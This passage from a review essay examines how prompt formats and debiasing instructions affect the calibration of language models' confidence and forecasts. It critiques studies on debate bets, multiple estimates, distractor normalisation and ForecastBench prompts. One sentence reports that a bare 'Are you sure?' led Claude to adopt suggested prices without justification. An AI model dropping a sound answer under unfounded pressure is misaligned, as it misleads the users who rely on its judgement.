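where c is the average confidence beforehand and a is the share of answers that are right. The models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when each appeared as their own answer, depending on the method. The upper figure means an average of 79% per option. With c = 0.79, a = 0.25 and d = 0.18, the Brier score improves by 0.16. The actual improvement for stated percentages was 0.195. Subtracting 18 points from every answer could therefore account for most of it.

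Some of the change may have affected wrong answers more than right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to a cluster of wrong answers in which models had up to 60% confidence when the answers seemed to be their own, but almost none when a user seemed to have written them. However, they found no clear overall difference between right and wrong answers, and did not report a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

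Tests without a list of options give better evidence that the method is useful. On school maths problems, common misconceptions and open-ended versions of the MMLU questions, ECE was lower for every model and every measure when the answer appeared in the user's message. Of the study's tests, the maths problems come closest to a test of easy questions. The larger Qwen and Gemma models probably solve most of them, and putting the answer in the user's message changed these models' ECE by no more than 0.02. It did not visibly make them underconfident, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't report results separately for easy and hard questions.

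The format cannot reduce accuracy if the user collects the answer first and asks about it afterwards. But the two versions of the request also differ in wording. One opens by telling the model to answer the question, then asks how confident it is that "your answer" is correct. The other opens by saying that an answer follows, then asks about "the answer". Any of these differences might contribute to the effect.

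Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think a model treats having produced an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. They note that flattery would have the opposite effect, because a model trying to please the user would be more confident in the user's answer. Another explanation is that models have learned that people who ask whether an answer is right are often unsure of it. Lower confidence would then be a sensible guess based on the user's likely doubt, but it could be wrong when the answer actually came from the model.

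### Asking a debater why it might lose

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested a debiasing instruction closer to the "consider the opposite" method used with people. Ten models debated policy questions, such as whether G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

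In the most informative debates, each model faced an identical copy of itself and was told so in the prompt. The two bets should then average 50%, even if one side of the question is easier to argue, because the debater on that side should bet as far above 50% as its opponent bets below it. Researchers can therefore measure overconfidence without deciding who won, which is useful because the models that judged some of the other debates often disagreed.

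The table shows what happened to the average bet under different prompts.

| What the prompt told the model | First bet | Last bet | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent is an identical copy | 64.08% | 75.20% | 11.12 |
| The same, plus a request to consider why the opponent could win | 67.03% | 70.08% | 3.05 |
| The same, plus a request to consider other perspectives | 71.00% | 76.74% | 5.74 |
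| The opponent is a highly skilled debater (in fact a copy) | 63.92% | 70.62% | 6.70 |
| The opponent is a copy, so the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.00% | 57.08% | 7.08 |

With no special instruction, the models became more confident as they read more of their opponent's arguments. Confidence rose by about the same amount in debates between different models, from 72.92% to 83.26%. Asking the model to think through why it would win, "but also explicitly consider why your opponent could win", cut the rise to 3.05 points.

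The smaller rise overstates this instruction's effect, because the bets also started about three points higher. By the end of the debate, the average bet was 5 points lower than without the instruction, but still 20 points too high. The request to consider other perspectives also reduced the rise, but it produced a higher final bet than no request at all, so a smaller rise during the debate does not necessarily mean less overconfidence at the end.

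The effect differed between models. Gemma 3 27B's bet rose by 17 points without the first instruction and by 3 with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's bet rose by 12 points without it and by less than 2 with it. The bets of DeepSeek's chat model and o3-mini rose by about 8 points with the instruction, much as they had without it. These figures come from only twelve bets per model in each round.

Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% reduced overconfidence in the final bet far more than asking for reasons did. But this prompt gives the correct answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the models judged their chances any better. The 50% figure is a useful anchor, though most of the models still moved away from it.

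Prasad and Nguyen did not compare their instruction with a neutral request of similar length. Bets are also an imperfect measure of probability judgements, because the winner of each debate took the loser's stake, and the bet that maximises a debater's winnings need not equal its chance of winning.

A debate has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether the instruction affects accuracy. It also can't show whether the instruction would lower confidence just as much in a debater that was likely to win, because debates between copies of the same model are even contests.

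### Telling the model which words to avoid

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* tests an instruction to avoid certain phrases. The researchers first used regression to find short phrases in a model's written reasoning that went with high confidence. Some of them sound hesitant, such as "options hmm" and "correct answer wait let" in one model. The researchers then told the model that the phrases they had found lead to overconfidence and asked it to avoid the five with the strongest link.

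They measured the token probability of the chosen answer, not stated confidence, on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. In the main experiment, ECE fell in six of the seven models and did not change in the seventh. The comparisons with other instructions make it doubtful that avoiding the phrases caused the drop. The averages in the table cover all seven models.

| Instruction | Average change in ECE | Models whose ECE fell |
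|---|---|---|
| Avoid the phrases, with a warning about overconfidence | −0.059 | 6 of 7 |
| Avoid the phrases, without the warning | −0.026 | 6 of 7 |
| Use the phrases | −0.040 | 5 of 7 |
| Avoid randomly chosen phrases | +0.042 | 0 of 7 |

Without the warning, the average benefit was less than half as large. Telling the models to use the phrases should have made them more overconfident, but it also lowered ECE in most of them. Since opposite instructions both tended to improve calibration, the improvement may come mostly from giving the model an additional instruction about its reasoning.

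The test with random phrases seems to point the other way, since calibration got worse in every model, but this comparison deserves little weight because one of its reported results is impossible. The phrases reportedly lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, when the model had got only 27.4% right to begin with.

Qwen2.5 is also a problem for the main result. Although it has 72 billion parameters, it scored little better than guessing until the instruction raised its accuracy to 50.1%. A fault in how it gave its answers seems a more likely cause of the low initial score than a lack of knowledge. Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 mini together account for about two-thirds of the average fall in ECE.

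Accuracy also changed in other models, rising from 75.9% to 82.6% in one and falling from 79.5% to 73.4% in another. In an additional test on DeepSeek-R1's Llama version, the instruction reduced ECE from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25%. ECE improved because the model was now roughly guessing and its confidence had dropped to match, while its Brier score got worse.

The instruction appeared to improve discrimination in the main experiment, where AUROC rose in six of the seven models. But the researchers had chosen the phrases using the same sets of questions as in that experiment. When they chose phrases from three sets of questions and tested them on two others, ECE fell in all five models tested, but AUROC fell in three, including a drop of 0.176 for Phi-4 mini. The paper does not report calibration separately for easy questions, so the instruction may also have made models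 underconfident on them.

### Does criticism make models overcorrect?

A prompt such as "Could you be wrong?" might lower confidence too far. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied a related situation in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then showed each model another model's answer and stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could choose both.

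The researchers sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with that answer or was missing. Some changes in the hidden condition were random, since the model had no access to its first answer. But showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, which fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding.

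A model that already favours an answer should change its confidence more after disagreement than after agreement. Suppose it is 75% confident in one of two answers (odds of 3 to 1), and a source that is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its odds by 0.3/0.7, which lowers its confidence to 56%. If the source agrees instead, the model should multiply its odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises its confidence to 87.5%. Since disagreement should move its confidence by 19 points and agreement by 12.5, a larger response to disagreement isn't enough to show a bias.

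Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with this standard and found that they departed from Bayes' rule by giving opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The models could thus be too confident in an answer when nobody questioned it and lose too much confidence when somebody did. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers report similar behaviour in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

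Prasad and Nguyen's debaters seem to contradict this, because opposing arguments made them more confident. But each debater had a side to defend and was judging its chance of winning, not which side was true. Kumaran and colleagues' models had no side to defend and were told how reliable the other source was. A model's response to opposition may depend on whether the request treats its answer as a position to defend or an estimate to revise.

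Neither experiment tests a bare follow-up such as "Could you be wrong?" That question contains no evidence about the answer, so a model should become less confident only if it finds a reason to. If it responds as though someone reliable had disagreed, it will overcorrect, and the harm will be greatest on questions where it was probably right. For example, the bare challenge "Are you sure?" led Claude to adopt the suggested prices without justification.

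Challenging a model's answers can make it less accurate overall, even if it abandons only a small share of its correct ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a follow-up prompt leads it to correct 30% of its wrong answers but abandon 10% of its right ones. It gains six correct answers and loses eight. A test of such a prompt should therefore count both kinds of change as well as measure confidence.

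### Instructions or changes of format?

The evidence is stronger for changing a prompt's format than for adding instructions. Asking models for an estimate without an answer and presenting the answer as the user's both lowered average calibration error in every model tested, and neither requires changing the answer. The first method was also tested against a good control, in which models gave the same kind of estimate after answering and remained much more overconfident. The instruction to debate left most of the error, and the instruction to avoid certain words did only slightly better than its opposite.

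Someone who wants to know how well a model will do on a batch of difficult questions can ask it for an estimate before it answers. To gauge confidence in a particular answer, it makes more sense to paste that answer into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be correct. Neither format is a safe default for easy questions, and neither has yet outperformed the simplest alternative, subtracting a fixed number of points from the model's ordinary confidence. Neither can be used when the answer is itself the probability of a future event, because both require an answer that is separate from the confidence in it.

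## Does asking for several estimates help?

A user who wants the probability of a future event can ask a model for several estimates and average them. In Jhang's experiments, asking for five estimates in one reply did not reliably reduce anchoring and made some answers less accurate. Other researchers have had better results from rating competing answers in separate requests and from averaging the forecasts of different models.

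In Jhang's example of Tomasz, GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2% when the request asked for a single number. When another request asked for five estimates, weighted by how likely the model thought each one was, their average was:

0.15 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 3% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.925%

If each weight is the probability that its estimate is right, the weighted average is the correct way to combine the estimates. But a model with consistent probabilities would give the same figure when asked directly. Asking for several estimates can therefore improve an answer only if the direct answer leaves out information the model has or could work out.

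The five numbers also come from one reply, so they are not independent judgements. The model wrote them in rising order on either side of 2%, as a person might write a range around an answer already chosen, and averaging such a list gives roughly that answer again.

### Five estimates after a suggested number

Jhang tested five models in six configurations, because Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at both low and high reasoning effort. The anchoring experiment used 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. Jhang presented each question with no anchor or with a high or low number labelled as random or reliable, and asked for either one estimate or five. Four other experiments covered hindsight, base rates, combined events like the one about Tomasz, and the influence of defaults.

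The plan contained 20 hypotheses for each configuration, or 120 possible tests. Jhang used a small preliminary run to drop most of the tests that could not give a clear result, for example because a model could already answer the questions correctly or because there were too few questions. That left 45 confirmatory tests. The other results are descriptive, so they can suggest an effect but not confirm one.

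The table gives the average anchoring index for each configuration. Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so that questions with answers in the dozens count as much as questions with answers in the millions.

| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
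| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 were already mostly unaffected by the random numbers and gave some weight to the reliable ones, so the format had little anchoring to remove.

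When the prompt asked for five estimates, the anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. These comparisons are descriptive, and both changes could be due to chance, with 95% intervals of −1.99 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and −0.79 to 1.10 for gpt-oss-120b. The only confirmatory test of whether the format reduces anchoring was on Sonnet 5.5, where the index fell by 0.06 and the interval included zero.

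The intervals are wide because the high anchor was only 2.25 times the low one. If a model's two answers to a question differ tenfold for a reason unrelated to the anchors, the index for that question is 2.8 or −2.8, which moves the average over 50 questions by almost 0.06. Erratic answers probably also explain why Qwen3-8B's index for reliable numbers was negative when it gave one estimate.

Asking for five estimates made gpt-oss-120b's answers steadier. The interval for its random-number index narrowed from between −0.92 and 0.97 to between 0.03 and 0.42. This format may have revealed some anchoring that noise had hidden, rather than causing it.

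### When the right answer is close to 100%

The clearest confirmed effect of the format was harmful. In the hindsight experiment, Jhang described 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one condition, the model read that one outcome had happened and then gave its probability. The right answer is 100%, so Jhang measured how far the model fell short.

gpt-oss-120b fell short by 7.2 points on average when asked for one estimate and by 17.9 when asked for five. The increase was 10.68 points (interval 7.61 to 13.81), and filling in the missing answers in the least favourable way reduced it only to 10.04. Of the 45 confirmatory tests, this was the only one whose whole interval lay beyond the smallest effect Jhang had decided was worth caring about, 5 points for probabilities.

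A likely reason is that no estimate can be higher than 100%. A model that lists five different numbers must put at least four of them below 100%, so the average is too low even if the model would otherwise correctly answer 100%. The people who filled in sliders for every possible outcome had a similar problem, because the form made it easy to spread their probability across the outcomes. For a very unlikely event, a varied list would raise the average above zero. This could help a model whose probabilities are too extreme, but it harms one that is rightly almost certain.

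The effect differed between models. Qwen3-8B's shortfall from 100% rose from 6 to 25 points, although this result is only descriptive. GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 0 to 0.9 points, a confirmed but very small effect. Sonnet 5.5's fell from 24.9 to 20.7 points, which was also confirmed. Sonnet 5.5 may have started so far from 100% because it sometimes took the question to be about how likely the outcome had seemed beforehand.

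In another condition, the prompt stated what had happened but asked the model to set that aside and reconstruct a prediction. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort overcorrected, giving the actual outcome a probability 3 to 4 points lower than when the prompt didn't include it. Asking for five estimates brought both models closer to their original predictions, and Jhang's tests confirmed this. But gpt-oss-120b, which had shown almost no shift, raised the probability of the actual outcome by 6 points with five estimates, though this result is descriptive.

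Twenty-one of the confirmatory tests compared asking for five estimates with asking for one. They confirmed only the five effects described above, three favourable and two harmful.

Asking for several estimates may also weaken a model's response to good evidence. In the experiment on defaults, an independent adviser who had reviewed a person's circumstances recommended one of two options. Changing which option the adviser recommended moved gpt-oss-120b's probability by 50 points when the model was asked for one estimate, but by only 27 when it was asked for five. For Qwen3-8B, the shift fell from 64 points to 36. These results are descriptive, and nobody knows how much weight the advice deserved.

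### Asking for weights and using them

Jhang's main experiment changed two things at once by having the model write more estimates and give each one a weight. A preregistered follow-up tested these changes separately on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. Some problems required the model to combine a base rate with new evidence. Others gave the success or failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall chance of success. All the problems had an exact answer.

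| Average error (percentage points) | One estimate | Step-by-step calculation | Several estimates, no weights | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a base rate with evidence | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Combining two groups' rates | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points on the base-rate problems and 2.05 on the group problems. For the replies that contained weights, Jhang compared the weighted average with a plain average of the same numbers, and the error differed by only about 0.05 points. The models therefore gave worse estimates when asked for weights, and the weighting itself barely changed the error.

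The weights a model gives its estimates can still be informative. In the preliminary run of the main experiment, Sonnet 5.5's error on base-rate problems was 0.88 points when its estimates were averaged using its own weights and 5.89 points with a plain average. A model that can produce the right answer may list it among several wrong ones and give it most of the weight, which a plain average ignores.

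Several weighted estimates beat a single one by 5.76 points on the group problems. The gain depended on Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Without Gemma, the average error rose by 2.8 points. Step-by-step calculation did far better on both kinds of problem, but those problems have exact answers, unlike a question about X's bankruptcy.

Another follow-up shows that a prompt can stop a model from copying numbers without making it more accurate. In an exploratory test on eight base-rate problems, Qwen3-8B's error fell from 33 points to 21 when it answered on a scale from 0 to 7 or 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. Jhang then ran a preregistered test with four models and 16 problems. When the problems stated their figures as percentages, 31% of replies on the 0-to-100 scale repeated one of those figures, compared with 1% or 2% on scales ending at 13 or 15. But the average error rose by about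 7 points.

The exploratory work had also suggested that models do better if they write a best estimate first and then list the others from lowest to highest. The preregistered test found no reliable benefit from either instruction across the four models combined.

### Rating competing answers separately

Five estimates of one probability are different from probabilities for several competing answers. At most one competing answer can be true, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. If the total is higher, at least one of the probabilities is too high.

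Asking about everything in one request makes such errors less visible. When Jhang asked separate questions about people like Tomasz, Qwen3-8B rated the combination 13 points higher than the less likely of its two parts, although a combination can't be more likely than either part. Asking for five estimates reduced the gap to 8.4 points, a change that could be due to chance. When a single request covered all the statements, the model rated the combination 2.75 points lower than the less likely part, as it should. However, a model can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers consistent without judging any of the probabilities better.

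Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask a model for its confidence in each answer separately. They suspect that mentioning a claim makes a model more confident in it, especially when it knows little about the subject. For example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

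Their method, DiNCo, has the model answer a question and come up with competing answers. The model then rates each answer in its own request, and the researchers normalise the result, which means dividing by the total:

normalised confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in all the answers

In the example, this gives 0.6/1.2, or 50%. If a third year also got 60%, the result would be 33%. When the total is below 1, the method leaves the confidence unchanged, so normalising can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence. A separate language model reduces the weight of competing answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the original. Finally, DiNCo averages the normalised confidence with the share of five newly sampled answers that match the original.

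The table compares methods for Qwen3-8B on trivia and for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a difficult factual test. In rows that involve rating an answer, except those marked "stated", confidence is the token probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Qwen3-8B: Brier | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: Brier | GPT-4.1: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
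| Rating the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| Several answers in one reply (stated) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
| Separate ratings, normalised | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.222 | 0.729 |
| DiNCo | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 |
| Separate ratings, normalised (stated) | – | – | – | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 |
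| DiNCo (stated) | – | – | – | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 |

Normalising also raised AUROC, because the totals tended to be higher for questions that the model got wrong, so its confidence in wrong answers fell further. On the trivia questions, even agreement among 100 sampled answers was a worse guide than DiNCo with its budget of ten.

The results are weaker for users who see only text. For GPT-4.1, DiNCo with stated confidence had almost the same Brier score as agreement among ten sampled answers, and it was considerably worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also compared stated ratings given in one reply with ratings from separate requests, using the same competing answers for both. Separate requests lowered GPT-4.1's Brier score from 0.337 to 0.270 but also slightly lowered AUROC, so the gain came from better calibration.

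Jhang tested a similar idea on problems with three possible answers, only one of them true. When the model had to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, the average error was 8.67 points. Jhang also let the model answer without that constraint and normalised the probabilities afterwards. The average error was then 7.40 points when the model gave all three probabilities in one reply, and 6.96 when it was asked about each option in a separate request. Both normalised formats improved on the first, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Neither reliably improved how often the model gave the highest probability to the right option.

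In Jhang's test, the separate probabilities already added up to 100.3% on average, so there was little excess to remove. Normalising should help much more with models like those that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, whose totals were far above 100%. For a yes-or-no event, a user can ask separately for the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't, then check whether the two add up to 100%.

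### Averaging across separate requests

Even estimates from separate requests have to differ for averaging to help. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that shows exactly how much the average gains:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the estimates − average squared distance of the estimates from their average

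Suppose two estimates are 20% and 60%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Averaging the estimates first gives 40%, which has a squared error of 0.36. The improvement of 0.04 comes entirely from the difference between the two estimates. The five weighted estimates for Tomasz are so close together that averaging them gives an improvement of less than 0.0002.

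The identity compares the average with a typical estimate, not with the best one. If an anchor raises every estimate by ten points, the estimates still differ from each other by the same amount, so averaging them does not remove the ten-point shift.

A model often gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Jhang repeated 96 single-estimate requests from the hindsight experiment, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave an identical probability in 70 of them. The least consistent configuration, gpt-oss-120b, did so in 36.

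When answers do vary, their errors may still be strongly correlated. If n estimates have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, averaging reduces the variance of the error to this fraction of its original value:

r + (1 − r)/n

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five estimates removes only 8% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes 40%.

Different models are a better source of disagreement. Aitchison and colleagues combined forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They scored the forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that mixing them gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Mixing in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points.

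The best set of five forecasts used four different models. Dropping Grok 4 made the set 1.7 points worse, more than dropping any other model did, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Aitchison and colleagues chose this set on the same questions they used to score it. They also allowed no more than three forecasts per model, so they never tested five forecasts from one model.

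Other work on combining models also suggests that independent errors are valuable. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a formula with a learned weight for each of 15 models. These weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of a model's errors and almost none with its accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), groups of different models improved their estimates by deliberating, while groups of copies of one model did not.

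Averaging one model's answers can work well when they vary a lot. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, made 960 requests to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about eight hard-to-estimate quantities. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced the error, and so did combining models. Rough guesses about large quantities can differ by a factor of ten or more, so averaging can cancel a lot of random error. Probabilities from the same model usually differ much less.

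Disagreement between estimates can also be a sign that the answer is unreliable. Brenne and Meske found that models gave wider ranges for the estimates they got more wrong, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.57. In an exploratory analysis of the anchoring questions, Jhang found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the spread of a model's five estimates and the error of their average. Some of this is because the models knew certain answers, which made both the spread and the error small. Questions about the future would be a harder test, because models can't know any of the answers.

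## Do debiasing prompts improve probabilities for future events?

Schoenegger and colleagues compared 38 prompts on real forecasting questions. Warnings about anchoring and overconfidence made almost no difference to accuracy. Prompts asking for base rates may have helped slightly, and a prompt asking for Bayesian updating made the forecasts worse.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, using a hundred questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. One was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. Another was whether the average temperature at a French airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December.

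The table shows ten of the prompts, including the plain control. The two right-hand columns give the change in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement. The control's Brier score was about 0.22.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change, simple analysis | Change, main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – | – |
| Warning about anchoring | 11.9 | −0.005 | 0.001 |
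| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Pros and cons | 15.2 | −0.014 | −0.009 |
| Premortem | 15.4 | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | 15.2 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Step by step | 17.2 | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| Propose five answers, then select one | 17.5 | +0.028 | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.025 | +0.030 |

### What the warnings changed

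The overconfidence warning didn't bring the models' forecasts closer to 50%. They were 13.7 points away on average, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt.

The anchoring warning moved forecasts closer to 50%, from 13.4 points away to 11.9, but did not reliably improve accuracy. It told the models not to be influenced by initial values and to "focus only on the evidence provided when making your probabilistic estimate", but the request contained only a question and no evidence. That may be why 23 of its 391 possible comparisons with the control are missing, while most of the other prompts are missing three at most. A model that follows the instruction literally has nothing to base a forecast on, so it could reasonably answer 50% or refuse.

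A third warning, against favouring round numbers, made the score worse by 0.007 in the simple analysis, which could easily be chance.

The overconfidence warning probably had little to correct. If d is a forecast's distance from 50%, written as a fraction, its Brier score is

0.25 + d² − d if the forecast is on the right side of 50%, and 0.25 + d² + d if it is on the wrong side

A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Moving a forecast further from 50% always increases the d² penalty, where d is the distance from 50%, so it improves the average score only if the forecast is on the right side often enough. The averages and spreads that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply an average penalty of 0.036 for the control prompt. Given that prompt's score of about 0.22, the best uniform correction would have moved every forecast roughly a tenth of the way toward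 50% and improved the score by less than 0.001. Individual models may have needed more correction, but taken together the forecasts were about as far from 50% as they should have been.

The same arithmetic explains why the Bayesian prompt worsened the score by 0.025. It raised the average penalty by 0.027, from 0.036 to 0.063, which accounts for the entire decline. The forecasts became much bolder but hardly any better at picking the right side. Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder, raising the penalty by 0.017, but the score improved by 0.016, so those forecasts must have been on the right side more often or by larger margins. Bolder forecasts are therefore weak evidence, on their own, of whether a prompt has helped.

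### Reasons, base rates and Bayes' rule

The premortem and the list of pros and cons both improved the score by about 0.01, but neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. Both prompts cover the two sides of the question, like Koriat and colleagues' request for one reason on each side, which did not reliably help their participants. Schoenegger and colleagues' nearest equivalent to "Could you be wrong?" was an instruction to review the answer for errors and omissions and revise it if necessary. Its simple improvement of 0.009 could easily have been due to chance.

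The premortem also suited these questions poorly, because the models had to imagine that it was "one year from now" and the event had or had not occurred. Every question resolved in December 2024, some only a week after the date in the question. A premortem with the right date might work better.

The two prompts about the frequency of similar events had the best and joint second-best results. One was the base-rate prompt, and the other asked "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" This matches the human evidence fairly well, since training that included base rates improved people's forecasts in the Good Judgment Project.

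Some of the gain may have come simply from lower forecasts. Both prompts lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to just under 43%. If fewer than 45% of the events happened, lowering every forecast a little would improve the score without any reasoning about base rates. Schoenegger and colleagues don't report the share that happened. If it was 35%, lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would improve the score by 0.005, about a quarter of the frequency prompt's simple improvement. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, where they gave PaLM 2, an older Google model, strategies that successful human forecasters use. Most events in their data did not happen, so the model's tendency to call events unlikely looked like skill. They therefore also scored the events that happened separately from those that didn't, and averaged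 the two scores.

The base-rate prompt helped while the Bayesian prompt hurt, although both start from historical data. The base-rate prompt then asks for an adjustment, whereas the Bayesian prompt asks for a new probability after "each new piece of information". Since the request supplies no information beyond the question, the model has to come up with its own, and it may count the same consideration more than once. For example, if it starts at 50% and lists three points in favour, each of which doubles the odds, it will arrive at 89%. If the three points are really one fact in different words, the answer should be 67%. Schoenegger and colleagues similarly suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning underneath. Nobody has checked the replies for double counting, but it would make forecasts more extreme without making them better informed, which fits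 the pattern in the scores.

The other harmful prompt had the model propose five answers, evaluate them and select one. Jhang's format averages five estimates, which at least limits the influence of an extreme one, whereas selecting a single answer does not.

### Why the two analyses disagree

When researchers test 37 prompts at the usual 5% level, chance alone will make about two of them look effective or harmful even if none does anything. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to limit the share of false findings among the results called significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. (If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller corrected figure, the smaller figure applies to both.)

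The simple analysis compares each prompt's average score with the control's. In it, eight prompts improved accuracy before correction, and three did after correction: the two about base rates and one asking the model to state a general principle first. In the main analysis, which accounts for differences between questions and between models, no prompt improved accuracy. The two harmful prompts reduced accuracy in both analyses. Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered both analyses and treated the second as primary.

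One reason for the disagreement is that the simple analysis treats about 390 forecasts as independent, although they are four models' answers to the same hundred questions. An instruction that happens to work well on one question may do so for all four models. If the effects on different models correlated at 0.3, the margin of error would be almost 40% wider than in the simple analysis, and the frequency prompt's result would no longer be statistically significant after the correction.

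This doesn't explain why the estimates differ, because a correction for multiple tests changes only p-values. Almost every estimate in the main analysis is about 0.005 less favourable than its counterpart. A likely explanation is that the software compared each prompt with the average of all the prompts instead of with the control. That would make the estimates average zero, and the 37 main estimates do so almost exactly, as do the 18 in the second study described below. If so, the figures of 0.000 and 0.001 mean that the two warnings did about as well as a typical added instruction, and the differences from the control are the simple ones, −0.004 and −0.005.

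The main analysis also seems to correct its p-values twice. The frequency prompt's result is 2.56 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of 0.010. This is the third smallest of 37 p-values, so the corrected value is 0.010 × 37/3, or about 0.13. The paper reports 0.13 as the uncorrected p-value and 0.77 as the corrected one. Only one correction is needed, and the result is still not significant after it, so the error makes the evidence look weaker than it is but doesn't change the conclusion.

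The average of the other prompts may be a better comparison than the control for judging a debiasing prompt. Of the 37 prompts, 25 scored better than the control in the simple analysis, including one that just printed the question twice (−0.009). Perhaps any extra text helps a little, or perhaps the control forecasts, which every comparison shares, happened to score badly on these hundred questions. In either case, an improvement of 0.004 over the control is no reason to credit the content of a warning about overconfidence, because repeating the question improved the score more.

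The results don't rule out a small benefit. After accounting for correlation between answers to the same question, either warning could have improved the score by 0.01 or slightly more. For comparison, the smallest yearly gain from the Good Judgment Project's training was 6%, which would be about 0.013 here.

### Combining the best prompts

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same hundred questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Most of the new prompts combined ones that had done well in the simple analysis. Others came from published forecasting research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools.

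No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. The best one combined the techniques borrowed from research on people: base rates, pros and cons, a premortem, alternative scenarios and the frequency question. It improved the simple score by 0.017 (p = 0.01 before correction and 0.105 after). The prompts that the automatic tools wrote improved it by 0.011 and 0.012.

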